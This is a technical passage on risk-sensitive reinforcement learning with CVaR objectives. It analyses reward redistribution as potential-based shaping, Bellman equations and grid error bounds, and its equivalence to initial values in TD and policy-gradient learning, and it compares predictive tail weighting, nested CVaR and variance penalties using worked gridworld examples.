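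The conditions exclude some common objectives. The function −z² satisfies the equation with κ = γ², but the theorem does not cover it in tasks that never end because it keeps getting steeper. Exponential functions do not satisfy the equation when γ is below 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lists mean-variance and entropic risk, which uses an exponential function, among the measures that depend on scale. A weighted combination of the mean and CVaR does not depend on scale.

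These restrictions don't apply to Chávez and Li's telescoping sum, which works for any function of the final total because it uses the running total in its original units. With a discounted return, the agent then also has to know the step number, since a reward of −10 counts for less later on. For tasks with a fixed length, Moghimi and colleagues similarly let the policy depend on time, so they no longer need preferences to be independent of scale. CVaR meets the scaling condition, so an agent optimizing it can do without the step number.

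Theorem 20 also rules out converting any objective that is not an expected value of some f. CVaR is one such objective, as an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues shows. At α = 0.5, a certain return of 0 has a CVaR of 0 and a coin toss between −1 and 2 has a CVaR of −1, so the agent prefers the certain return. Now suppose that in each case the agent has a 50% chance of getting 2 instead.

| Option | Returns (probability) | CVaR at 0.5 |
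|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 0 (1) | 0 |
| Coin toss | −1 (1/2), 2 (1/2) | −1 |
| Certain 0, half replaced by 2 | 0 (1/2), 2 (1/2) | 0 |
| Coin toss, half replaced by 2 | −1 (1/4), 2 (3/4) | 0.5 |

The preference reverses even though both options changed in the same way. An expected value cannot produce this reversal, because mixing in the same outcome would move both averages in the same way, so no per-step reward can represent CVaR directly. The designer has to fix a threshold first, which makes the objective an expected shortfall, and still needs the outer search to find the best threshold.

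### What changes in the Bellman equation

The redistributed reward therefore already followed from Theorem 20 when Muni and colleagues published their paper. They contribute an analysis of the resulting Bellman equation for CVaR, along with algorithms that use it. The equation is

v̄(s, z) = max over a of { min(0, z + r) − min(0, z) + γ E[v̄(s′, (z + r)/γ)] }

Unlike the terminal-only value v, v̄ is bounded. Adding the return to the budget changes min(0, z) by at most the size of the return, so |v̄| is at most r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute one-step reward. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 10, the bound is 100.

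v̄ also stops depending on z when the budget is outside ±100. It is zero above 100, because the agent cannot fall below its threshold. If the budget is below −100, the agent cannot get back to its threshold, so v̄ is the best expected return. A program can therefore replace any budget outside this range with the nearest limit without losing accuracy, which stops budgets from growing indefinitely as the program divides them by γ.

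The update defined by this equation's right-hand side is also a contraction. If two guesses for v̄ differ by at most D at every state and budget, they differ by at most γD after one update, because the reward is the same for both and future values are multiplied by γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single bounded solution from any bounded starting point. In the example above, starting from zero gives an initial error of at most 100, which falls below 0.01 after 88 updates.

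The terminal-only equation shrinks differences by the same factor, so it pulls every bounded function to zero. Redistribution changes what the updates converge to. In the earlier example where the reward is always 0, the correct value is now v̄ = 0, so the shrinking removes errors instead of correct values.

The two equations are the same equation in different variables, since substituting v = v̄ + min(0, z) into one gives the other. If exact updates of the terminal-only equation start from min(0, z) and those of the new equation start from zero, they correspond at every stage. The terminal-only updates therefore converge correctly from any function that stays within a fixed distance of min(0, z), a much wider class than the one Bäuerle and Ott used. The main practical advantage of the new version is that a programmer can store the values in a finite table and start them at zero.

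### The cost of a finite grid

The budget can be any real number, so a table needs a grid of budgets with some spacing Δ. Muni and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive, in which case a larger budget never lowers v̄. Rounding every new budget down to the grid therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, and rounding up gives an upper bound.

The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a designer can subtract a constant from every reward. This lowers all returns by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the subtraction continues after the robot reaches its goal. Otherwise long trips would lose more than short ones.

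Each rounding changes the budget by at most Δ, and the agent rounds once per step. The discounted sum of these errors is at most

γΔ + γ²Δ + γ³Δ + … = γΔ/(1 − γ)

The CVaR formula divides values by α, so the error in the best CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

Muni and colleagues' main experiment uses γ = 0.9 and 5,000 budgets between −110 and 110, a spacing of about 0.044. This table shows the bound for that grid and the number of budgets needed to bring it down to 1:

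| Risk level α | Bound with 5,000 budgets | Budgets needed for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | about 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | about 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 7.9 | about 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 39.6 | about 200,000 |

One step in a crater gives a reward of −10, and no return can be below −100, so an error bound of 39.6 at α = 0.01 is too loose to be much use. The bound loosens even faster as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as low as −1,000, so 5,000 budgets between −1,000 and 1,000 are 0.4 apart. The factor γ/(1 − γ) also rises from 9 to 99. The bound is then 39.6 even at α = 1, and 792 at α = 0.05.

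These are worst-case figures, and rounding errors may be much smaller in practice. A user can bound the actual error by solving the problem twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, because the best CVaR must lie between the two results. The policy found by rounding down has a true CVaR at least as high as the calculated one.

The bound is loose at small α because the threshold formula divides any error in the value by α. The terminal-only scheme uses the same formula, so redistribution does not cause the looseness. The table could also be cut nearly in half when rewards are never positive, because v̄ is then the same for all negative budgets and a single entry per state could cover them.

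Muni and colleagues also prove that Q-learning with redistributed rewards converges to the correct values for the grid, under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration. Because the algorithm updates the values for all budgets after each move, the agent has to keep trying every action in each environment state, but not at every budget. The theorem assumes this exploration happens and gives no estimate of how many episodes the agent needs.

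### The gridworld experiment

Muni and colleagues tested the method on the crater grid introduced at the beginning, which has four rows and five columns. The robot moves in the intended direction three times in four and otherwise slips, usually sideways. They ran value iteration and Q-learning with ten random seeds each. Value iteration is given the slip probabilities and solves the equation by repeated updates, while Q-learning learns from experience over 75,000 training episodes. Each run produces a policy for every risk level, and Muni and colleagues tested each policy on 10,000 trips.

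As α fell, the worst returns improved and the robot entered fewer craters. At small α, both algorithms achieved a higher CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. Q-learning matched value iteration closely at most risk levels, and its values converged after about 50,000 iterations. Q-learning was less consistent between α = 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches to the longer route. Small errors in the values matter most there because the two routes are almost equally good. Muni and colleagues also solved the problem with finer and finer grids, and the gap between the upper and lower results shrank as their theory predicts.

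The comparison with value iteration shows that Q-learning finds the correct solution, and the comparison with the risk-neutral policy shows that this solution is risk-averse. In a summary for general readers, Muni and colleagues write that sparse rewards in earlier approaches cause "learning to stall or collapse". Neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests this claim, because no agent in either is trained on the terminal-only reward.

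The training setup also made exploration easy. Each episode began in a random safe cell, so the robot often started near the goal. The probability of a random action fell gradually from 100% to 10% over 100 million steps. If each step was one move in the grid, the 75,000 episodes would have needed to average more than 1,300 moves to complete the schedule. That is unlikely in a grid of only twenty cells, so the robot probably acted almost at random throughout training. Q-learning can still find the best policy this way, but only because the grid is small enough for random movement to cover it.

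The missing comparison would be easy to run because every trip ends at the goal. By Wiewiora's result, it would be equivalent to training the same terminal-only agent from two sets of initial Q-values, zero and min(0, z), apart from small rounding differences.

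## What redistribution changes for a learning algorithm, and where it stays silent

We can calculate much of what that comparison would show. The redistributed reward is zero until losses use up the agent's cushion, so how much earlier the penalty arrives depends on when that happens.

### A crater after eight cheap steps

Suppose a robot starts with a budget of 12 and there is no discounting. It takes eight steps that cost 1 each, crosses a crater that costs 10, and finishes with three more steps that cost 1 each.

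| Step | Environment's reward | Budget afterwards | Redistributed reward | Terminal-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1 each | 4 after step 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −10 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| 12 | −1 | −9 | −1 | −9 |

Redistribution moves two-thirds of the penalty to the step where the loss happened. But if the robot's real mistake was a wrong turn at step 1, the first penalty still comes eight steps later.

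The number of steps with no reward depends on the starting budget. These are the redistributed rewards for the same trip:

| Starting budget | Steps with zero reward | Rewards after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The environment's own rewards | −21 |
| 5 | First 5 | −1 three times, −10, −1 three times | −16 |
| 12 | First 8 | −6, −1 three times | −9 |
| 21 or more | All 12 | None | 0 |

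A more risk-averse agent starts with a larger budget. The outer search maximises η minus the expected shortfall divided by α, or equivalently αη minus the expected shortfall. Lowering α makes a high threshold less valuable but leaves the shortfall unchanged, so the best threshold can only fall or stay the same. In Bäuerle and Ott's gambling example, the best threshold on total cost likewise rose with risk aversion. On a given trip, the most risk-averse agent therefore waits longest for its first nonzero reward.

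### The same updates from a different start

Suppose the robot repeats this trip in every episode and learns by one-step TD with a step size of 1. All estimates start at zero. The estimate for the first state then develops like this:

| Episode | Terminal-only reward | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | −6 |
| 10 | 0 | −7 |
| 11 | 0 | −8 |
| 12 | −9 | −9 |

Redistribution brings most of the penalty into the first state's estimate three episodes sooner, but that estimate doesn't become correct any sooner. The estimate for the decision just before the crater also changes three episodes sooner, falling to −6 in the first episode. Under the terminal-only scheme, it stays at zero until the fourth. If the robot had 100 steps left after the crater instead of three, the terminal-only estimate would stay at zero until episode 101.

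A terminal-only agent whose estimates start at min(0, z) would produce the numbers in the last column. The state after the crater has a budget of −6, so its estimate starts at −6, and the estimate for the state before the crater becomes −6 in the first episode.

Wiewiora proves the general result by comparing TD errors. Let one agent learn values Q from redistributed rewards, and let another learn values Q′ from the terminal-only reward, starting from Q′ = Q + min(0, z). Before the last step, the second agent receives no reward, so its TD error is

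γ max Q′(s′, z′, a′) − Q′(s, z, a)

Replacing Q′ by Q + min(0, z) turns this into

γ min(0, z′) − min(0, z) + γ max Q(s′, z′, a′) − Q(s, z, a)

The first two terms are the redistributed reward, so this is also the first agent's TD error. At the last step, the terminal-only penalty replaces γ min(0, z′), and the errors match again. Both agents therefore change their values by the same amount, and the gap between Q′ and Q stays at min(0, z).

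This gap is the same for every action in a given augmented state, so an agent that chooses actions by comparing their values will behave identically under both schemes. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax policies all choose this way. Wiewiora extends the result to other TD methods and to eligibility traces. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict because the proof assumes that both agents learn from the same experience. For a table of values, this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, since two agents that behave identically in the same environment collect experience with the same probabilities.

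Reusing recorded moves under other budgets can further reduce the remaining difference. On the short route from S to G with a budget of 5, the robot slides into the crater on one trip in ten. With one-step TD and estimates that start at zero, the estimate for A first includes some penalty after the second slide with redistribution (20 trips on average) and after the third without it (30 trips). But an agent that updates every budget after each move, as the Q-learning agent of Muni and colleagues does, can learn the penalty for moving from B to G at a budget of −7 from a trip without a slide. It then usually needs only two slides, with or without redistribution.

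### A reward only at the goal

Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent starts with a budget of −1, so it has a shortfall unless it reaches the goal.

| Outcome | Environment's reward | Redistributed reward | Terminal-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1 at the goal | 1 at the goal | 0 |
| Fails | 0 | 0 | −1 at the end |

Redistribution reproduces the environment's own sparse reward, and it can make exploration much harder than the terminal-only scheme does. An example is the lock with 20 choices between two buttons, where the agent can see its position and a wrong choice ends the episode. Both agents use one-step Q-learning, start with all values at zero, and pick the highest-valued action, breaking ties at random.

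Under the terminal-only scheme, a wrong choice gives −1, so the value of that button becomes negative and the agent presses the other one next time. It fails at most once per position and opens the lock within 21 episodes. Under the redistributed scheme, a wrong choice gives 0, which the agent already expected, so its values don't change before the first success. It therefore presses buttons at random and needs about a million episodes on average to open the lock.

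The difference comes entirely from the starting values. No terminal-only value can be above zero, so an agent that starts at zero gives every untried action the best possible value. The redistributed agent behaves like a terminal-only agent that starts at −1 everywhere, which is the value of failure. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, optimistic values keep it polynomial.

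A designer can restore the optimism by starting the redistributed values at −min(0, z), which is 1 here. This makes the agent equivalent to the terminal-only one that starts at zero. If rewards are never positive, no correction is needed, because the final shortfall is at least as large as the current one and min(0, z) is therefore never too low. It is also closer to the true value than zero is, so the agent spends less time on actions already known to incur a shortfall.

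Subtracting a constant from every reward has a similar effect. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding a constant b to every reward raises all true values by b/(1 − γ). A network that starts near zero then behaves as if it had started at −b/(1 − γ) on the original task. With b = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, that starting value is 10. In their maze, where only the goal gave a reward, a negative shift helped Q-learning more than a bonus for rarely visited states.

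Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this shift can change the best policy in tasks that end, because longer episodes then collect more of the constant. They also note that if all of a shaped Q-learning agent's values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only if its reward, including shaping, is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. For an agent with redistributed rewards whose values start at zero, gains below the threshold therefore raise an action's value, uncovered losses lower it, and all other steps leave it unchanged.

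Many potentials break this pattern when there is discounting. If the potential is positive and rises only slightly, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be negative, which penalizes the agent for progress. The CVaR potential avoids this because the budget update divides by γ and the shaping formula multiplies by γ. The two factors cancel, so a reward of 0 always gives a redistributed reward of 0.

### Policy gradients

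A policy-gradient method can judge an action by its reward-to-go, the discounted sum of rewards from that step onward. Under the terminal-only scheme, the reward-to-go at step t of an episode with T steps is

γᵀ⁻ᵗ min(0, z_T)

Under the redistributed scheme it is

γᵀ⁻ᵗ min(0, z_T) − min(0, zₜ)

The extra term depends only on the budget before the action, so it acts as a baseline. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the chosen action. Subtracting a number b from the reward-to-go of every action changes the average update by b times the sum of the changes in the action probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that a baseline can still change how much individual updates vary.

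In the 12-step crater example, the baseline is zero for as long as the robot has a cushion:

| Step | Reward-to-go, terminal-only | Reward-to-go, redistributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | −9 | −9 |
| 10 | −9 | −3 |
| 11 | −9 | −2 |
| 12 | −9 | −1 |

Redistribution therefore affects only how this method evaluates actions taken after the robot has fallen below its threshold. The method evaluates a wrong turn at step 1, or the move into the crater, the same way under both schemes. When the starting budget is positive, redistribution doesn't help a method that evaluates every action by the total for the whole episode, because both schemes then have the same total.

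Below the threshold, redistribution can greatly raise or lower the variance. Suppose the robot has a budget of −10 and one choice left, which it makes by tossing a coin. Its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the first action. The update is half the reward-to-go if the robot takes the first action, and minus half the reward-to-go if it takes the second.

| First and second action | Average update, both schemes | Standard deviation, terminal-only | Standard deviation, redistributed |
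|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Gains 10 or 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

In the first row, the terminal-only scheme adds an earlier shortfall of 10 to the reward-to-go of both actions. Redistribution removes that shortfall and leaves only the difference the robot can still influence. In the second row, the robot can recover nearly all of its shortfall, so the terminal-only rewards are close to zero and the redistributed rewards are large.

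*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that in one-step episodes, shaping with a positive potential increases the variance if the potential is more than twice the reward for every action. The second row is the same case with the signs reversed, since the potential is −10 and the terminal-only rewards are 0 and −1. If the per-step rewards are never positive, subtracting the current shortfall brings the reward-to-go closer to zero without passing it. Each step's update can then only shrink, while its average stays the same, so its variance cannot rise.

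Actor–critic methods already subtract a value, learned by the critic, from the reward-to-go. If that value is exact, the result is the advantage, which shaping does not change. Redistribution can therefore help only while the critic is inaccurate.

Many actor–critic methods also discount later TD errors by an extra factor λ for each step. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) interprets this as shaping the rewards with the learned value function and then applying the steeper discount γλ. The timing of rewards can then change the score each action gets. Suppose λ = 0.9 in the crater example and the critic still outputs zero everywhere. The move into the crater gets −8.4 with redistribution and −6.6 without it, and the action at step 1 gets −3.6 with it and −2.8 without it. The scores would match if the terminal-only critic started at min(0, z)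 instead of zero.

### Whether it is only a better starting guess

If a TD learner stores the value of every budget exactly in a table and every episode ends, redistribution only gives it better starting values. A programmer could keep the terminal-only reward, initialize the table to the current shortfall, which is min(0, z) in terms of rewards, and get the same learning curve. Bäuerle and Ott already start their own iteration from this shortfall.

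But programmers usually start the values at zero, as Muni and colleagues do in both of their algorithms. For the terminal-only value, zero is wrong by at least the whole current shortfall if rewards are never positive, and if episodes never end, every update is zero. The starting values can also determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells, Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the true optimal values as its potential, the best guidance a potential can offer. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

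The equivalence can also fail when a program stores only some budgets. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −10 and 10, and the table stops at −100. An agent with a budget of −95 and a reward of −1 moves to a budget of −106.7, which the table replaces with −100. If the values start at min(0, z), the terminal-only update gives 0.9 × (−100) = −90 instead of −96, and later updates shrink the values further. With redistribution, the agent gets −1 for the step and looks up the remaining value at −100, which is the same as at −106.7.

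Rounding budgets to a grid causes smaller errors of the same kind. Below the threshold, the terminal-only value changes by one unit for every unit of budget, so each rounding adds an error of up to γ times the grid spacing. If rewards are never positive, the redistributed value doesn't depend on the budget below the threshold, so rounding has no effect on it.

The two schemes also differ when a time limit ends an episode. If the program stopped the crater trip after ten steps, the robot would already have received −6 and −1 under redistribution. Under the terminal-only scheme it would have received nothing, unless the programmer also applied min(0, z) at the time limit. Without that penalty, an agent could learn to avoid any shortfall by staying away from the goal until time runs out. Müller and Kudenko saw a related failure in a grid with a cost for every step. They shifted the potential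 to suit the starting values, which created a large positive reward whenever an episode ended, including at the time limit. In some runs, the agent then kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

A neural network has no table entries to initialise. A programmer could first train it to output min(0, z), but this would not be equivalent to redistribution, because every later update can also change the network's output for states the agent has not visited. A fixed offset avoids the problem:

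Q′(s, z, a) = min(0, z) + N(s, z, a)

Because the offset has no adjustable parameters, the network learns only N, and the substitution used for the table also applies. A Q-learning network trained this way on the terminal-only reward makes the same updates as one trained on redistributed rewards, as long as both start with the same N.

The offset also keeps the network's outputs small, since the redistributed values are bounded and the terminal-only values are not.

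These calculations do not show how much faster a network would learn. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that shaping leaves policy gradients unchanged in theory, but that function approximation and exploration rules can keep an agent from reaching the best policy in reasonable time. Müller and Kudenko found that small changes to a potential can matter in practice. They trained a network to drive a car out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step and a potential based on speed, and shifted the potential to add various constants to the shaping rewards. Only the runs with a constant of 0 or 1 solved the task reliably, and 1, which cancels the −1 per step, worked best.

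## Other per-step signals: tail probabilities, nested risk and learned decompositions

The redistributed reward stays at zero while the robot still has a cushion, even when a large loss has become certain. In the crater example, the robot is penalised for climbing out but not for sliding in. Some methods react sooner by predicting how the episode will end. Others measure risk separately at each step, which gives immediate feedback but usually changes what the agent optimises.

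### Weighting each reward by the chance of a bad ending

The usual CVaR policy gradient uses only the worst fraction α of episodes. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, use every episode and multiply each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail, with a return at or below the threshold η.

To see why this works, let I be 1 if the episode ends in the tail and 0 otherwise. Without discounting,

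min(0, return − η) = I × (r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …) − I × η

The agent does not know I until the end. When it receives the reward rₜ, however, it can estimate pₜ, the probability that I will turn out to be 1 given everything so far, including rₜ and the next state. This probability is the average of I over all the ways the episode could continue, and rₜ is the same in all of them. Replacing I with pₜ therefore leaves the average unchanged:

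E[min(0, return − η)] = E[p₀r₀ + p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …] − η × P(tail)

These are the signals for the trip through the crater, with η = −5 and a starting budget of 5:

| Move | Environment's reward | Chance of ending in the tail | Weighted reward | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| A to C | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C to B | −10 | 1 | −10 | −7 |
| B to G | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

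The weighted rewards total −12.1 on this trip. On a clean trip, the first move gives −0.1 and the others give 0. The average over both kinds of trip is −1.3, and subtracting η × 0.1 brings it to −0.8. The redistributed rewards also average −0.8, but their totals differ from the weighted ones on every trip, at −8 on one trip in ten and 0 on the rest.

The redistributed and weighted rewards also differ below the threshold. Suppose a robot with a budget of −2 loses 1 and then has a 60% chance of gaining 5 on its last move. The redistributed reward is −1 for the loss and +3 for the gain, if it happens. The weighted reward is −0.4 for the loss and zero for the gain, because an episode with the gain doesn't end in the tail.

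If returns have a continuous distribution, the best threshold η puts a fraction α of episodes in the tail, and the expected weighted total equals α × CVaR. If many episodes have a return exactly equal to the threshold, these two values can differ by up to |η| times the probability of that return. On the long route, for example, every return is −5, so at α = 0.2 the weighted total is −5, while α × CVaR is −1.

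### Less noise in the policy gradient

On the short route, the first move earns a reward of −1 on every trip. If the algorithm weights this reward by I, it contributes −1 on one trip in ten and nothing on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the algorithm weights it by the predicted probability instead, it contributes −0.1 every time. Kim and Min prove that this replacement never increases the variance of an individual term. They cannot guarantee the same for the whole update, because the terms may be correlated.

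The method was tested on a version of blackjack in which the player draws random numbers between 0 and 4 and can stop at any point. The player keeps the sum unless it exceeds 21, which brings a penalty of about 30. The baseline was the same method without predicted weights. At α = 0.1, adding the weights cut the variance of the updates from 97.59 to 33.66 at the risk-neutral policy, and from 24.01 to 6.71 at the best CVaR policy. The full method also reached the best policy faster.

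In a second test, on real stock prices, the method earned a higher cumulative return than its competitors, which is weak evidence that it reduced the worst losses. The paper's policies depend only on the environment's state, which is not enough to optimize CVaR in general, but in both tests the state happened to include a running total.

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) also reweights experience, but it gives every step of an episode the same weight, based on how the episode's total reward ranks within a batch. If two episodes start identically and then diverge, their shared early steps can get different weights, whereas weights based on predicted probabilities are the same until the episodes diverge.

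Predicted weights also let the algorithm judge an action only by the rewards that follow it. The earlier weighted rewards are already fixed when the agent acts, so leaving them out does not change the average update. This does not hold if the weight depends on the final total, because an action can then determine whether the episode ends in the tail, and therefore whether earlier losses count. Markowitz and colleagues also leave out earlier rewards and argue that this does not change the average update, but that is not true in general for a sharp cut-off such as CVaR.

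### The Q-learning version

For Q-learning, Kim and Min learn two functions of the state, budget and action. The predictive tail probability g is the chance that the episode will end in the tail. The predictive tail value f is the expected remaining return, counting only episodes that end there. Converted to the budget z used here, they satisfy

g(s, z, a) = E[g(s′, z + r, a′)]

f(s, z, a) = E[f(s′, z + r, a′) + r × g(s′, z + r, a′)]

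where a′ is the policy's next action. At the end of the episode, f is 0, and g is 1 if the budget is zero or less and 0 otherwise. The second equation resembles an ordinary Bellman equation with r × g as the reward.

The agent picks the action with the highest f + zg. The second term is essential, as the choice at S with a budget of 5 shows:

| Route | f | g | f + 5g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
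| Long | −5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximised f alone would take the short route. The long route has a lower f only because all its trips end exactly at the threshold and so count as tail episodes, although none has a shortfall.

Kim and Min assume that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability. Their proofs use this assumption to ensure that the tail probability changes smoothly with the threshold. The two recursions and the formula f + zg hold without the assumption, as the long route illustrates.

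They also assume a fixed last step, which is harder to avoid. The equation for g has no reward and no discount factor, so any constant probability satisfies it, and only the condition at the last step determines the right solution. Muni and colleagues list this restriction among the method's drawbacks, along with the need to learn two functions instead of one.

The method does not necessarily learn faster than the terminal-only scheme. Consider what one TD update does to f + zg. The target for f is f′ + rg′, where f′ and g′ are the current estimates for the next step, and the target for g is g′. Combining them gives

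f′ + rg′ + zg′ = f′ + (z + r)g′

This is f + zg evaluated at the next step with the new budget, which is the same target that the terminal-only agent uses. So if both agents store their values in tables, start from matching values and use the same step size throughout, f + zg always equals the terminal-only value and the two agents behave identically.

This is because the agent also has to learn the weights, and it gets information about them only at the end. On the earlier 12-step trip, with the same settings, the estimate of f + zg for the first state therefore first changes in the twelfth episode, as with the terminal-only reward, instead of the ninth. The agent can calculate the redistributed reward from its budget without learning anything first.

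The policy-gradient version avoids this lag by training its predictions at every step directly on whether the episode ended in the tail. In Q-learning, the split could still help if f and g have different step sizes or are represented by neural networks. Kim and Min argue that an agent can estimate how often episodes end in the tail more reliably than how bad those episodes are, especially from few examples. They suggest training g with a loss designed for probabilities, which is impossible when a single function combines frequency and severity.

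### The decision tree and the gridworld

Kim and Min compared their Q-learning algorithm with a risk-neutral policy and with a terminal-only CVaR algorithm, at a risk level of 0.1.

In the decision tree, the agent first receives a random reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It then has up to two chances to stop with a fixed reward or continue with a random one. The risk-neutral policy always continues and averages 5.0. The best CVaR policy stops at the first opportunity if the first reward is −0.2 or less, and at the second if the total so far is 1.1 or less. Because stopping gives a fixed reward, the tree violates the assumption of continuous returns, apparently without harm.

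The gridworld has 8 rows and 10 columns. The robot gets about 50 for reaching the goal, about −50 for hitting an obstacle and −1 for any other move. It moves in a random unintended direction 30% of the time.

| Environment | Risk-neutral CVaR | Kim and Min's CVaR | Best possible CVaR | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 91% |
| Gridworld | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 | 50% |

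Kim and Min describe both results as close to optimal, which is accurate for the tree but overstated for the gridworld. Even the best gridworld policy has a CVaR below −50, so most of the worst 10% of its trips probably still involve a collision.

The terminal-only algorithm was less stable in both environments. In the tree environment, where each algorithm had ten runs, it varied widely and settled on a worse policy. Kim and Min acknowledge that it would also reach the best policy under ideal conditions.

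This doesn't fully supply the missing comparison between late and per-step rewards, because the two algorithms also differed in how they chose starting budgets and possibly in how their values were initialized. The terminal-only algorithm was a reasonable baseline in some respects, since it stored its values in a table, had the same listed settings, and updated all 251 budgets on its grid from each recorded move. But it began every episode at its current best budget, whereas the new algorithm also tried random budgets around its best one. In the gridworld, the new algorithm started from values trained on a risk-neutral policy, and it failed to find a good route without them. The description of the terminal-only algorithm includes no such step, though the settings may have applied to both.

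In the gridworld, f and g had the same fixed step size of 0.01. If the updates were ordinary TD updates, f + zg would have followed the terminal-only values exactly, so the per-step weights could not have produced any of the difference. The random budgets and perhaps the pretraining are more likely explanations. The cause is less clear in the tree, where the step size was 0.01 for f and 0.0001 for g, and the Adam optimiser rescaled the updates. The two algorithms were therefore not equivalent, and the better result could have come from the weights, the step sizes or the random budgets.

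### Measuring risk one step at a time

A designer could avoid both the budget and the predictions by penalizing risk at each step. To see what this changes, suppose a robot makes ten moves, each with a 0.1 probability of incurring a loss of 1. The losses are independent on rocky ground, but on clay they depend on the weather. One trip in ten is wet, and every move on a wet trip incurs a loss of 1. Dry trips incur no losses.

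| Measure, with α = 0.1 | Rocky ground | Clay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −1 | −1 |
| Variance of the reward for one step | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CVaR of the reward for one step | −1 | −1 |
| Nested CVaR | −10 | −10 |
| Static CVaR | −2.85 | −10 |

Clay is much more dangerous, because a bad trip costs 10, but only static CVaR reflects this.

#### Nested CVaR

Nested CVaR applies the risk measure again at every step:

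CVaR[r₀ + CVaR[r₁ + CVaR[r₂ + …]]]

Each inner CVaR is conditional on the state at that point. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* that any time-consistent risk measure with a few standard properties must have this nested form. When the measure depends on the past only through the current state, it has a Bellman equation on the environment's own state. The agent needs no budget, each reward enters the equation immediately, and the best plan never changes halfway through.

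This often makes agents extremely cautious. On rocky ground, nested CVaR evaluates each step by its worst tenth of outcomes, which is equivalent to ten losses in a row, although that happens on only one trip in ten billion. A nested agent would accept a guaranteed loss of 9 to avoid this trip, while a static CVaR agent would accept at most 2.85.

In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), the agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state where it can take 0 for certain or gamble. The gamble gives −2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, planning to gamble gives a static CVaR of 0.7, and planning to take the 0 gives 0. The nested agent refuses the gamble because it evaluates only the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes, which is −2. In a longer version of the problem, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an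 extremely small chance of losing 5.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) likewise warns that nested risk can be much more conservative than static risk and harder to interpret. But it can also be less conservative. Suppose α = 0.5, and half the time the agent loses 2. The other half of the time it enters a state where it loses 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. The CVaR in that state is −100 × 0.01/0.5 = −2, so nested CVaR is −2 overall. The worst half of all episodes contains every loss of 100 and otherwise losses of 2, so static CVaR is −2.98. Nested CVaR is less conservative here because it averages the losses of 100 with zero losses from the same state before comparing that state with the certain loss of 2.

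Having a reward in every Bellman update does not guarantee fast learning either. Nested risk is hard to estimate from samples, so Ruszczyński and Zhang replace it with a similar measure based on small batches, such as the expected worst value among N sampled next states. Their algorithm's regret bound contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps in an episode, so it grows exponentially with episode length. With batches of two and 30 steps, this factor is about 540 million, though the bound may be far from tight.

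Nested risk suits a decision-maker who will reassess the remaining risk at every step and wants a plan they won't want to change when they do, but not someone who cares about the worst 10% of complete trips.

#### Penalties on the variance of rewards

Another option is to penalize variation. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) distinguishes methods that use the variance of the total return from methods that use the variance of the per-step reward. The per-step version comes from Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*. Their agent in effect maximises the average of

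r − λ(r − J)²

where J is the policy's average reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty arrives with the reward that causes it, and the values satisfy a linear Bellman equation.

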